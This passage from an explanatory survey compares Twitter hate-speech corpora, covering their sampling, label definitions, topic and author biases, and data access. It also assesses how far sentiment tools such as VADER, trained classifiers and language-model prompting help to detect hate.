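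A boosted sample can still give an honest estimate of how common abuse is if the researchers record how they drew it. *A large-scale crowdsourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians* (2019) did this by weighting each tweet according to its chance of selection. Suppose a rough classifier flags 2% of all tweets, and annotators label 500 flagged tweets and 500 others. They find 200 abusive tweets in the flagged group and five in the other. Abuse makes up 20.5% of the labelled tweets, but the estimate for Twitter is much lower:

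0.02 × (200 / 500) + 0.98 × (5 / 500) = 0.8% + 0.98% ≈ 1.8%

More than half of this estimate depends on five tweets. If the annotators had found eight, the estimate would have been 2.4%. Weighting removes the bias, but leaves a lot of uncertainty about how much abuse the rough classifier misses.

Rahman and colleagues borrowed a method called pooling from research on search engines. They trained five kinds of classifier on each of five earlier corpora and ran all the resulting classifiers on a large random sample of tweets. A tweet entered the pool if any classifier scored it above a threshold, and annotators labelled a random selection from the pool. Labelling only the highest-scoring tweets would have produced less varied hate. About 14% of the selected tweets were hateful, so 1,000 hateful tweets would cost around $3,700 instead of $52,000.

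To check what keyword searches miss, Rahman and colleagues compared hateful tweets with and without a word from a long list of slurs and swear words:

relative coverage = 100 × hateful tweets without a listed word / hateful tweets with one

Their corpus scored 14.6%, which means that about one hateful tweet in eight contained no listed word. Founta's corpus scored 10.4%. Rahman and colleagues give all four keyword-based corpora in their comparison 0%, apparently because they assume that every tweet in them contains a listed word. That is doubtful for Waseem and Hovy's corpus, since one of its keywords, "MKR", is not a hate word. Pooling can also miss hateful tweets, because annotators only see tweets that at least one classifier flags. The new corpus can therefore have the same gaps that all the old ones share.

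Active learning is an alternative that needs only a handful of labelled tweets to start. A classifier selects the tweet most likely to be hateful, an annotator labels it, and the classifier retrains before selecting another. In a simulation, Rahman and colleagues found about 80% of the hateful tweets in their corpus after labelling half of it. They ran the simulation only on tweets that pooling had already selected, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on Twitter as a whole.

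For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) paid 20 trained annotators to write short texts that a classifier would mislabel, instead of collecting real posts. They had first trained the classifier on 11 existing corpora, and they retrained it on the new texts after each of four rounds. From the second round on, half of the entries were versions of other entries that annotators had changed as little as possible to reverse the label, for example by replacing a minority with the local council as the target of an insult. The first classifier mislabelled 54.7% of the annotators' entries and the last mislabelled 27.7%, although the annotators had become more skilled by then.

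The result is 41,255 deliberately difficult texts, which are useful for training but reflect the habits of the people who wrote them. In the second round, some annotators reused one sentence and changed only the name of the group. This made the label easy to learn, so Vidgen and colleagues banned such templates. They also found that the classifier scored much lower on texts by annotators whose work it had not seen in training, because its higher scores had come partly from recognising individual writers.

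### The main corpora compared

The table adds two corpora to those described so far. HatEval, from a 2019 competition, contains English and Spanish tweets about immigrants and women. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built *HateXplain* from posts collected by keyword from Twitter and the social network Gab, and asked annotators to highlight the words that justified each label. A dash marks a figure missing from the comparisons used here.

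| Corpus | Year | Source | Size | Labels | Share hateful | Agreement | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 2016 | Twitter | 16,914 | Racist, sexist, neither | 31.7% racist or sexist | Kappa 0.84 | Studying sampling bias |
| Davidson and colleagues | 2017 | Twitter | 24,802 | Hateful, offensive, neither | 5% | 92%, by the labelling platform's own score | Separating hate from swearing |
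| Founta and colleagues | 2018 | Twitter | 80,000 | Abusive, hateful, normal, spam | 7.5% of judgements | At least four of five people agreed on 56% | Training a general abuse classifier |
| OLID, by Zampieri and colleagues | 2019 | Twitter | 14,100 | Offensive or not; targeted or not; type of target | 32.9% offensive, 8.2% aimed at a group | First two people agreed on about 60% | Telling insults to individuals from insults to groups |
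| HatEval | 2019 | Twitter | 19,600 | Hateful or not; aggressive or not; individual or group | – | – | Hate against immigrants and women |
| HateXplain, by Mathew and colleagues | 2020 | Twitter, Gab | 20,148 | Hateful, offensive, normal; target; highlighted words | 29.5% | Alpha 0.46 | Checking which words a classifier relies on |
| *Learning from the Worst*, by Vidgen and colleagues | 2020 | Written by annotators | 41,255 | Hateful or not; type; target | 54% | Alpha 0.52 to 0.82, for rounds two to four | Adding difficult training examples |
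| *Latent Hatred*, by ElSherief and colleagues | 2021 | Mostly Twitter | 22,584 | Explicit hate, implicit hate, neither; six types of implicit hate | 39.6% | All three people agreed on 46% | Implicit hate |
| Rahman and colleagues | 2021 | Twitter | 4,999 | Hateful or not; target; highlighted words | 14.1% | Kappa 0.16 | Hate without the usual keywords |

The agreement figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. Waseem and Hovy labelled the tweets themselves and had one outsider review their work, so their kappa of 0.84 measures how far one reader accepted existing labels. Rahman's kappa of 0.16 comes from crowd workers, who agreed 72% of the time. If each worker calls about 21% of tweets hateful, two of them will agree on about 67% by chance (0.79² + 0.21²), so 72% is only slightly better. Rahman and colleagues point out that kappa is sensitive to rare classes and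 prefer AC1, which gives 0.58. The low kappa is still a reason to be cautious about any one tweet's label.

Founta's 7.5% for hate is a share of individual judgements, so it is not directly comparable with the 5.0% of tweets that Rahman and colleagues counted as hateful in a later, larger release of the same corpus.

HateXplain's total is more misleading for anyone interested in tweets, because only 708 of its 5,935 hateful posts came from Twitter. Mathew and colleagues found that 47% of the Gab posts were hateful, compared with 8% of the tweets. A classifier could do well on this corpus partly by learning how people write on Gab, and it would have few hateful tweets to learn from.

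### Football, cooking and three busy accounts

When hateful tweets in a corpus share a topic, a classifier can learn the topic and ignore the hate. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, looked for this by calculating which words were most strongly associated with abuse in several corpora. Their measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares the share of abuse among tweets containing a word with the share in the whole corpus:

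PMI = log₂ [share of abuse among tweets with the word / share of abuse overall]

If 35% of the tweets in a corpus are abusive, but 90% of those containing "commentator" are, the word's PMI with the abusive label is log₂(0.90 / 0.35) ≈ 1.4. A word that is equally common in abusive and harmless tweets has a PMI of 0.

In Founta's corpus, nine of the ten highest-ranked words were swear words or slurs, and the other was "idiot". In Waseem and Hovy's, the highest-ranked words included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because many of the sexist tweets were about women presenting football. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's corpus and ran it on 500 other tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive.

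One of the cooking show's contestants was called Kat, and Waseem and Hovy list "kat" among the letter sequences that best predicted sexism in their classifier. Mentioning someone with that name could alone have made a tweet more likely to be labelled sexist.

When Wiegand and colleagues deleted 25 misleading topic words from Waseem and Hovy's corpus, the macro-F1 of their classifier, trained and tested on that corpus, fell from 80.5% to 74.7%. That is a smaller drop than one might expect, but they had picked the words from only the top 100, so others probably remained. The problem also occurs outside sport. In a corpus about antisemitism, "Hollywood" was one of the best predictors of abuse, and in a Facebook corpus ordinary Arabic first names were strongly associated with abuse.

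Waseem and Hovy's corpus also depends on very few writers. They counted 613 users who wrote the sexist tweets but only nine who wrote the racist ones. Wiegand and colleagues found that one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets and two others wrote over 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising the style or favourite subjects of these three accounts, without learning to detect hate. For years, studies of abusive language used this corpus more than any other, and some researchers reported better results on it after giving their classifiers information about the author. Limiting the number of tweets per author avoids the problem. In Rahman's collection, 9,534 people wrote the tweets and only seven contributed more than two.

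It is less clear how much of the trouble comes from the sampling method itself. Wiegand and colleagues compared corpora from different websites, so the websites could have caused some of the differences. *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) repeated the comparison within two large collections of comments, one from Wikipedia and one from the platform Civil Comments, drawing some samples at random and others by topic. The table shows a classifier's F1 for abusive comments.

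| Collection | Random samples | Samples chosen by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65.6% | 52.0% |
| Civil Comments | 33.7% | 28.9% |

Abuse was harder to detect in the topic samples, but the difference between the two collections was larger. Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the texts can matter more than the sampling method. However, the two sources also differed in how abuse was defined. They counted a Wikipedia comment as abusive if it was labelled "toxic" or "severely toxic", and a Civil Comments one if its toxicity score was at least 0.5. Neither collection contains tweets, and they could not reproduce the effect of a few accounts writing most of the abuse.

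### The same label with different meanings

Researchers often merge corpora to get more training data. This works only if the labels mean the same thing in each corpus, and often they don't. For example, the same invented tweets get different labels under the guidelines of three corpora.

| Tweet | OLID | Founta and colleagues | *Learning from the Worst* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dropped my f***ing phone in the bath again" | Offensive, no target | Abusive | Not hateful |
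| "People who vote for that party are vermin" | Offensive, aimed at a group | Probably abusive | Probably not hateful |
| "White people are filth" | Offensive, aimed at a group | Hateful | Not hateful |

In OLID, any profanity counts as offensive, even if it is aimed at no one, and the group category includes political affiliation. Founta and colleagues began with separate labels for offensive, abusive and aggressive tweets, but merged them under "abusive" because annotators kept confusing them. Their definition of hate lists characteristics such as race and religion but not politics. Vidgen and colleagues exclude attacks on white people, men and heterosexuals from their definition of hate, whereas HateXplain has a category for each of these targets. A classifier trained on these corpora combined would learn from contradictory labels.

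Waseem and Hovy's definition is unusually broad. A tweet needs to meet only one of 11 criteria, which include criticising a minority without a well-founded argument and supporting a "problematic" hashtag. They labelled one tweet sexist although it only called a dish of lemon tarts on *My Kitchen Rules* horrible. Their outside reviewer disagreed with that label, and 85% of the reviewer's disagreements with them concerned sexism. Davidson's annotators tended to treat sexist words as merely offensive, so a tweet insulting women could easily be labelled "offensive" in that corpus but "sexist", and therefore hateful, in Waseem and Hovy's.

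Some labels are wrong by the corpus's own rules. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier whose predictions differed from 597 of HateXplain's 1,922 test labels. Two researchers reviewed these cases and judged 335 of the labels problematic (17% of the test set), including "normal" labels on posts that insulted a group. They reviewed only these disagreements, so they would have missed any wrong label that the classifier also predicted. Faulting the labels also makes the classifier look better, which may have biased their judgments. Even so, with so many doubtful labels, a difference of one or two points between classifiers on HateXplain means little.

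The annotators' background may explain some odd labels. The tweets in Founta's corpus are in English, but 48% of the annotators came from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States. Many annotators may have missed slang or local references, although five people judged each tweet.

### Languages, countries and targets

Most hate speech corpora are in English. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity report that models do worse in languages such as Arabic, Indonesian, Amharic and Swahili, and that translating posts into English can lose their cultural context. They recommend using native speakers as annotators and involving local people in defining hate speech. *AfriHate* (2025) is an attempt to do this for African languages.

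*From Languages to Geographies* (2024) found that English was becoming less dominant, but that corpora in English, Arabic and Spanish drew too many of their tweets from a few countries. For English, these were mainly the United States and Britain. Because countries that share a language can differ in culture, someone moderating English tweets in Nigeria or India may have little suitable training data, despite the size of the English corpora.

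Turkish shows how coverage can look better than it is. *From Languages to Geographies* lists several Turkish corpora, including the following:

- 10,224 tweets found by searching for the names of target groups, such as Jews
- 1,278 tweets found with keywords about immigrants
- 4,683 tweets about refugees
- 2,240 tweets about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict
- 31,290 Instagram comments from accounts that often posted homophobic or other hateful content

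A developer could combine the tweets to get more than 18,000 examples, but most would come from arguments about a few groups. *SarcasTraps* (2026), a study of sarcasm in Turkish hate speech, cites two other Turkish resources. HATECAT-TR, a 2025 dataset, marks the hateful part of each text and assigns it to a category. In a 2022 project, Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz labelled 100,000 tweets in Turkish and 100,000 in English, and divided them equally among five subjects.

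Corpora in English concentrate on some targets too. The hateful posts in HateXplain most often attack Black people, Muslims and Jews. Mathew and colleagues also gave annotators categories for Hindus, Buddhists, Christians and Indigenous people, among others, but dropped any group that appeared in fewer than 100 posts, which excluded these four. *Learning from the Worst* has a wider spread of targets because Vidgen and colleagues gave their writers a list of 29 identities. It still has 2,278 entries attacking Black people and 2,192 attacking women, compared with 575 for disabled people and 410 for Arabs.

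These numbers don't measure which groups receive the most hate on Twitter, because a search can find attacks on a group only if its keywords include words that people use about that group. Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets are mostly about Islam and Judaism. This is unsurprising, because their search terms included "islam terrorism" and "arab terror" and one account wrote nearly all the results. Such gaps also affect the classifier. Davidson and colleagues' model detected common kinds of hate fairly well, such as racism against Black people, but missed rarer ones, including a tweet calling for the deportation of Chinese people.

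### Getting hold of the tweets

Twitter restricted the republication of tweets, so many projects, including Waseem and Hovy's, released only an ID number and a label for each tweet. Anyone who wants the text must request each ID from the platform's data service (API), which returns nothing if the tweet is no longer available.

Hateful tweets are more likely to disappear than others, because platforms remove them and suspend the people who write them. Users also delete tweets they regret. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 tweets, 1,000 of them hateful. If 40% of the hateful tweets and 15% of the others have vanished, 8,250 remain and the hateful share has dropped from 10% to 7.3%. The missing tweets are probably also the most blatant ones. Two teams that download the corpus a year apart will have different test sets, so they can't properly compare their results. Deletions can also bias the original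 sample. The study of women journalists and politicians could draw only on tweets that still existed when its collection began, so its estimate of abuse may be too low.

Releasing the text avoids this decay but makes other checks harder. Zampieri and colleagues stored no tweet IDs or user information in OLID, and replaced usernames and links with placeholders. This protects the people who wrote the tweets, but it also means that nobody can count tweets per author or look up the conversation around an ambiguous reply. The invented texts in *Learning from the Worst* have no original to delete and no private author to protect.

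Recovering old tweets now costs money. X ended free API access for academic researchers in 2023 and has changed its prices and plans several times since. A team rebuilding a corpus from IDs should check the current price and test a few hundred IDs before paying for the rest.

Researchers who study risks to people in the European Union can also request data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It requires very large platforms such as X to give qualifying researchers access to public data. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and show that they need it to study "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content. Since October 2025, researchers at recognised institutions have also been able to apply through a national regulator for non-public data. Access is still not easy,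 and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. Researchers studying current hate in Europe have a good case under Article 40, but those who only want to recover old training tweets may struggle to show that they are studying a systemic risk.

### Choosing a corpus

The choice of corpus should start from the classifier's task. A refugee charity in Britain, for example, might want to find English tweets that attack refugees so that its staff can report them.

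1. **Compare the definitions.** The charity should label about 50 real tweets under its own rules and then under each corpus's guidelines. OLID would do badly here because its main label includes swearing at nobody in particular.
2. **Count the examples that fit.** HateXplain has over 20,000 posts but only 708 hateful tweets, and refugees are the target of just some of those. *Learning from the Worst* has 533 entries attacking refugees and 823 attacking immigrants, none of them real tweets. HatEval is the closest match in subject, although its definition and its countries of origin still need checking.
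3. **Look for shortcuts.** The charity should list the words with the highest PMI and, if the corpus identifies authors, count the tweets from each. If "border" or "boat" is near the top, Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding randomly chosen tweets that contain the word, since most of them will be harmless.
4. **Read the labels.** A hundred tweets are enough to reveal a serious mismatch. It helps to include some on which a trial classifier disagrees with the annotators, because errors are easier to find there.
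5. **Test on a second corpus.** Wiegand's classifier scored 80.5% on Waseem and Hovy's tweets when it had trained on others from the same corpus, but a classifier trained on that corpus scored only 60.9% on Founta's. A large drop suggests that the classifier has learned the peculiarities of one collection, or that the two definitions differ.
6. **Label some new tweets.** The charity should draw its final test set from the tweets its staff will actually see, either at random or with recorded weights. Most published corpora can't replace this step, because their creators raised the share of hate on purpose. *HateDay* is an exception, but it covers a single day in 2022, and the charity needs to know how the classifier handles what people write about refugees now.

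## Scoring sentiment, and how far it helps to find hate

Sentiment scores are easier to get than hate-speech labels. Free programs calculate them in a fraction of a second, and there are large corpora for training new programs. Researchers looking for hate have therefore often started from sentiment, using it either as one clue among several or as a substitute for a hate-speech classifier.

### Adding up the values of words

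The simplest method is to look up each word in a list. *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) describes a free program of the same name, designed for social media. Hutto and Gilbert gathered over 9,000 words, emoticons, abbreviations and slang terms, and had ten people rate each one from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive) without seeing it in a sentence. They kept about 7,500 terms whose average rating was not zero and on which the raters did not differ too widely. "Good" has the value 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. A developer's page, also called *VADER*, quotes the entry for "hate", whose ten ratings ranged from −4 to −1 and averaged −2.7.

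A few rules then adjust these values. Hutto and Gilbert found the rules by reading 800 strongly positive or negative tweets. To measure the size of some effects, they asked 30 people to rate altered versions of the same tweets, for example with an extra exclamation mark. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the rules as they work in NLTK, a free collection of language software:

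- **Negation.** A word such as "not" or "don't" shortly before a listed word multiplies its value by −0.74.
- **Intensifiers.** "Really" or "very" directly before a listed word moves its value 0.293 further from zero, and "slightly" moves it 0.293 closer. The effect is a little weaker from two or three words away.
- **Capitals.** A listed word in capitals moves 0.733 further from zero, unless the whole tweet is in capitals.
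- **Exclamation marks.** Each one, up to four, moves the tweet's total 0.292 further from zero.
- **"But".** Values before the word "but" count half, and values after it count one and a half times.

The program adds up the adjusted values to get a total, x, and converts it into a score between −1 and 1:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

| Tweet | x | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate Mondays" | −2.7 | −0.57 |
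| "I really hate Mondays" | −2.7 − 0.293 = −2.993 | −0.61 |
| "I HATE Mondays!!!" | −2.7 − 0.733 − (3 × 0.292) = −4.309 | −0.74 |
| "I don't hate Mondays" | −2.7 × −0.74 = 1.998 | 0.46 |
| "It will be great when they have all gone home" | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| "Send them all back where they came from" | 0 | 0 |

The last two scores assume that the lexicon lists none of the other, ordinary words in those tweets. A tweet with no listed words always scores 0, so a demand to expel a group can score as neutral, or as positive if the writer looks forward to it. On the same assumption, "I hate women" scores −0.57, the same as "I hate Mondays", because the program has no rule about whom or what the writer hates.

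The NLTK version of VADER ignores words in hashtags, so "#hate" adds nothing to a tweet's total unless the user removes the # sign before scoring. socius-org's *VADER*, a guide to the word list, reports 15 duplicate entries. One is the emoticon "D:", which is listed with values of both 1.2 and −2.9.

The user must also choose the score below which a tweet counts as negative. Hutto and Gilbert counted a score below −0.05 as negative and one above 0.05 as positive, but the package documentation, vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, gives 0.5 as the typical cut-off. "This phone sucks" scores −0.36 ("sucks" has the value −1.5), which is negative by the first rule and neutral by the second. Two studies that report the share of negative tweets according to VADER may therefore not be comparable.

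Hutto and Gilbert tested VADER on 4,200 tweets, using the average rating of 20 people as the correct answer. It sorted the tweets into positive, negative and neutral with an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for individual raters. This result probably overstates how well VADER works, because the raters had the same screening and training as those who had rated its word list, and 200 of the test tweets were artificial ones written to test its grammatical rules. Hutto and Gilbert report that other systems of the time reached only about 60% to 70% accuracy when sorting social media posts into three classes.

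### Learning from labelled tweets and emoticons

A trained classifier needs labelled tweets instead of a list of word values. Human annotators can label them, but using emoticons as labels is cheaper. Many people end a tweet with ":)" or ":(", so a developer can collect these tweets, treat the emoticon as the label, and delete it from the text to make the classifier learn from the words.

Sentiment140, which Go, Bhayani and Huang of Stanford University created in 2009, contains 1.6 million training tweets labelled by their emoticons. Its main attraction is its size, but emoticons are only a rough guide to feeling, particularly when the writer is sarcastic. The method also gives no neutral examples, so a classifier trained only on these tweets has to label even neutral text, such as a bus timetable, positive or negative. Other researchers have used hashtags as labels. The Twitter Emotion Corpus,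 as *Multi-Task Learning with Sentiment, Emotion, and Target Detection to Recognize Hate Speech* describes it, has 21,051 tweets whose writers had tagged them with an emotion such as anger or joy.

The best-known hand-labelled tweets come from SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams test their systems on the same data. Its 2016 sentiment corpus has positive, negative and neutral tweets about people such as Steve Jobs, products such as the Kindle, and events such as an earthquake in Japan. TweetEval, a benchmark from 2020, combines SemEval's sentiment data with six other tweet classification tasks, including hate speech, offensive language and stance.

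The classifiers have changed more than the corpora. Hutto and Gilbert found that VADER usually matched or beat the standard methods of 2014, such as naive Bayes and support vector machines, even on the type of text those methods had been trained on. Developers now usually train an encoder model instead. One that many researchers use with TweetEval's labels was first trained on 124 million tweets, according to *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025).

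### Asking a language model

The third method is zero-shot prompting, in this case asking a large language model whether the tweet is positive, negative or neutral. It works well for simple questions. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) compared it with a logistic regression classifier trained on all the available examples, in several languages. GPT-4 and an open model, Aya Expanse, did better than the trained classifier on sentiment but worse on the other three tasks. All the models did unusually badly on French sentiment.

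Logistic regression is a weak baseline, however. *A High-Scale Assessment* cites earlier work in which encoder models trained for a specific task, such as sentiment classification, did better than GPT-4 given no examples. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) summarises a test by Zhang and colleagues on 26 datasets. Language models were satisfactory at simple sentiment classification but fell behind smaller trained models on harder tasks, though they did much better than the smaller models when few labelled examples were available. Classification also gets harder as the number of classes increases. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis* (2025) reports earlier studies in which ChatGPT reached 97% of a trained model's accuracy on simple classification, but only 52.4% accuracy when sorting reviews into five grades, against 65.6% for a trained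 model. The language models in these comparisons are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the gap may well have closed.

The wording of the prompt still matters. *A High-Scale Assessment* used GPT-4o-mini to score tweets about scientific research. Its answers agreed closely with those of the TweetEval encoder when the prompt defined each sentiment category, but less well when it did not. Without definitions, it is unclear whether a tweet that reports a cancer drug's failure in a neutral tone should be scored as negative or neutral. Agreement between models is weak evidence, but the result suggests that a team should write down what it means by "negative" even for a task that seems this simple.

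### How many negative tweets are hateful?

None of these methods measures whether a tweet attacks a group, so how well they find hate depends on how far the negative and hateful labels overlap. *HierSentNet* (2024) measured this overlap by running VADER on the corpus of Davidson and colleagues, with −0.05 as the cut-off for negative. The last column below is the share of negative tweets in each class multiplied by the size of that class in the released corpus.

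| Class | Tweets | Average score | Share negative | Negative tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 1,430 | −0.35 | 66.8% | about 955 |
| Offensive | 19,190 | −0.29 | 65.1% | about 12,490 |
| Neither | 4,163 | 0.09 | 24.9% | about 1,040 |

A filter that flagged every negative tweet as hateful would have a recall of 67% but a precision of only 6.6% (955 / 14,485), barely better than the 5.8% from flagging tweets at random. Sentiment distinguishes abusive tweets from harmless ones here, but it hardly distinguishes hate from ordinary insults and swearing. Offensive tweets are unusually common in this corpus because it came from a keyword search. In a more ordinary sample, most of the tweets wrongly flagged would be harmless rather than offensive. If 1% of tweets were hateful and the rest were like the "neither" class, about 2.6% of the negative tweets would be hateful.

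Posts about football show a similar overlap. *Catching Stray Balls* (2025) compared the sentiment of hateful, toxic and obscene posts with that of the whole collection, using Cliff's delta. This measure pairs each problematic post with every post in the collection, then subtracts the share of pairs in which the problematic post scores lower from the share in which it scores higher. The result was −0.5 for hateful posts, so, ignoring ties, a random hateful post was more negative than a random post from the collection about 75% of the time. It was −0.47 for toxic posts but only −0.3 for obscene ones, since fans also swear when they are pleased. *Catching Stray Balls* suggests sentiment as a supplementary signal, which seems about right, because a difference of this size is useful for choosing which posts to read first but not for labelling them.

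The overlap between negative sentiment and hate also depends on the subject. In *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech*, about 65% of misogynistic posts by incels (men who blame women for their lack of a partner) were negative. Sentiment analysis was less accurate on tweets about South Africa, partly because many word lists give "apartheid" a negative value, so a factual sentence about the founding of Orania, a town only for white Afrikaners, was scored as negative. Some hateful tweets are also cheerful. The hate tweets in *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter* were least negative when they mentioned Austrians, whom the writers congratulated on the far-right Freedom Party's success in the 2017 election.

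Averaging over a person's tweets may make sentiment more informative. *Analyzing the hate and counter speech accounts on Twitter* (2018) applied VADER to the tweet histories of users who had posted hate and users who had argued against it, and found more negative sentiment in the first group. But this is a difference between groups, and negative sentiment alone can't identify a hateful user, because many people write gloomy tweets without hating anyone.

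### Adding sentiment to a hate-speech classifier

Sentiment is a poor filter on its own, but it can help a classifier that combines it with other clues. Developers commonly add it in one of two ways. The first is to give the classifier a sentiment score as an extra input, or feature, as Davidson and colleagues did in 2017. The second is multi-task learning, which trains one model on both sentiment and hate. The two tasks share most of the model, and a small separate part for each produces the label. Because sentiment data are plentiful and hateful examples are scarce, this gives the shared part more text to learn from.

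Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Detection based on Sentiment Knowledge Sharing*, reported one of the larger gains from multi-task learning. Their model also used a dictionary of derogatory words, which they kept in the version without sentiment for a fair comparison. Brivio and Çöltekin (2022), in *[¬Re] Hate Speech Detection based on Sentiment Knowledge Sharing*, repeated the experiment ten times with the published code and could not reproduce the gain.

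*Multi-Task Learning with Sentiment, Emotion, and Target Detection*, by Plaza-del-Arco, Halat and colleagues, added three tasks to the encoder model BERT: predicting a tweet's sentiment, its emotion, and whether its target was an individual, a group or something else. They tested the model on data from HASOC, a competition in which a single label covers hate, offence and profanity.

| Study | Test corpus | F1 without extra tasks | F1 with extra tasks |
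|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | HatEval | 61.3 | 65.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues | 94.3 | 96.3 |
| Brivio and Çöltekin | HatEval | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Brivio and Çöltekin | Davidson and colleagues | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | HASOC 2019 | 78 | 80 |
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | HASOC 2021 | 79.0 | 79.5 |

The weighted averages for Davidson's corpus mostly reflect the non-hateful tweets, as the original classifier's overall F1 did. For the hateful class alone, F1 in the replication was around 0.45. Adding sentiment raised it very slightly, because it improved precision but lowered recall. Brivio and Çöltekin are cautious about their failure to replicate the other results, because the published code was incomplete, they had to guess some settings, and Zhou and colleagues answered only some of their questions. They also suggest that sentiment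 is a poor clue in these two corpora because many non-hateful tweets are insults or angry replies to abuse.

A more basic problem with the experiment is that its "sentiment" data probably weren't labelled for sentiment. Zhou and colleagues used 31,962 tweets from the data-sharing site Kaggle, 2,242 of them negative and 29,720 positive. The dataset's name and size match those of a practice dataset from the training website Analytics Vidhya. Joshi (2018), in *Comprehensive Hands on Guide to Twitter Sentiment Analysis with dataset and code*, says the labels in that dataset mark whether a tweet is racist or sexist. The platform Hugging Face hosts what looks like the same collection, also with 31,962 training tweets, and its *Dataset Card for Tweets Hate Speech Detection* gives the two labels as "hate-speech" and "no-hate-speech". In the card's example of a harmless tweet, the writer complains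 about a selfish father who drags his children into his dysfunction. If the datasets are the same, Zhou and colleagues trained their model to treat this tweet as positive.

The original gain, if real, would then show only that more hate-speech data helps a classifier. The replication used the same tweets, so it isn't good evidence against using sentiment either. Anyone citing either paper for or against using sentiment should check the labels first.

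The results of Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues are more reliable here because their sentiment labels came from SemEval. The gain was small, but recall for hateful and offensive tweets rose by 6 percentage points on the 2019 data and 3 points on the 2021 data, so the model missed less abuse. It is unclear how much of this came from sentiment, because the best version also learned emotions and targets. Awal, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *AngryBERT*, also reported improvements on three hate-speech datasets after adding sentiment classification and target identification together. Identifying the target is plausibly more valuable than classifying sentiment, since the definition of hate includes a target but not negative feeling.

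*HierSentNet* tested the effect of sentiment alone by adding VADER's scores to classifiers trained on Davidson's corpus. When the training gave extra weight to the rare hateful class, macro-F1 changed by between −0.6 and 0.0 points, and F1 for hate did not change significantly. Without the extra weight, one classifier gained 0.4 points in macro-F1 but did no better on hate. The classifiers' main error was to label hateful tweets as merely offensive, which happened to 40% of them. Sentiment could not help separate the two classes because both are about equally negative, and VADER's scores duplicated information the classifiers already had from the words in the tweets. *HierSentNet* does not rule out that specific emotions, or sentiment towards a particular target, would be more useful.

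A developer with limited time should therefore improve the hate-speech labels before trying sentiment. An extra task is worth testing if the aim is to miss less abuse. The comparison should report F1 for hate separately and include several runs, because the gains are often no larger than the variation between runs.

### Sentiment about a group is not stance towards it

Researchers also use sentiment to follow public attitudes. A typical study collects all tweets that mention a group, calculates the average sentiment for each week, and treats a fall as a sign of growing hostility. This inference is unreliable because a negative tweet that mentions a group may be negative about something else.

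Suppose someone burns down a mosque, and a researcher counts the tweets that mention Muslims in the weeks before and after the attack.

| | Week before | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets mentioning Muslims | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Negative tweets | 3,000 (30%) | 26,000 (65%) |
| Hateful tweets | 200 (2%) | 200 (0.5%) |

The share of negative tweets has more than doubled because people are writing about their grief and their anger at the arsonist. The number of hateful tweets hasn't changed, and their share has fallen. A graph of average sentiment would still show a sharp drop, just as it would during a wave of hate.

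Both hateful tweets and tweets sympathetic to the victims of hate can score as negative, which makes some published correlations hard to interpret. *Hate speech and hate crimes* (2023) found that tweets on topics related to Black and LGBTQ+ people tended to have lower average sentiment when there were more hate crimes against these groups. It suggests that negative sentiment can create a social environment that promotes such crimes. But the crimes could equally have caused the negative tweets, many of which may have come from the victims' supporters. The correlation is consistent with both explanations, and separating hateful tweets from sympathetic ones would be a first step towards deciding between them.

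These researchers usually want to know a writer's stance, meaning whether the writer is for or against a given target. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) criticises studies that use a sentiment tool to measure support for a target. Sentiment in its basic form depends only on the text, whereas stance requires a named target and can be inferred from information about the user as well as from the text. Three invented tweets about refugees show how stance, sentiment and hate can differ.

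| Tweet | Sentiment | Stance towards refugees | Hateful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Another boat sank last night and nobody came to help them. I feel sick." | Negative | In favour | No |
| "Delighted that the council has voted to keep the refugee centre out of our town!" | Positive | Against | Not under most definitions |
| "Refugees are parasites." | Negative | Against | Yes |

Some tools measure sentiment towards a named target instead of the tweet's overall feeling, which is closer to stance but still different. *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024) explains that the target of a stance may be missing from the text, or the writer may express feeling about something else. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) gives the example of a tweet that attacks Mitt Romney, Barack Obama's opponent in the 2012 US presidential election. The writer probably favours Obama, though the tweet doesn't mention him. A program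 can infer this only if it has some information about how the two are related.

Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) studied the difference between stance and sentiment in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, labelling 4,870 tweets for both. SemEval used the corpus for a stance competition. Knowing a tweet's sentiment helped to predict its stance but was not enough. Sentiment also helped in *TTLab at StanceEval-2026* (2026), a study of Arabic texts, where adding sentiment labels raised the average F1 for "in favour" and "against" from 84.9 to 86.3. That is the mean of only three runs, and the labels came with the competition data, so a team working with new tweets would first have to produce its own.

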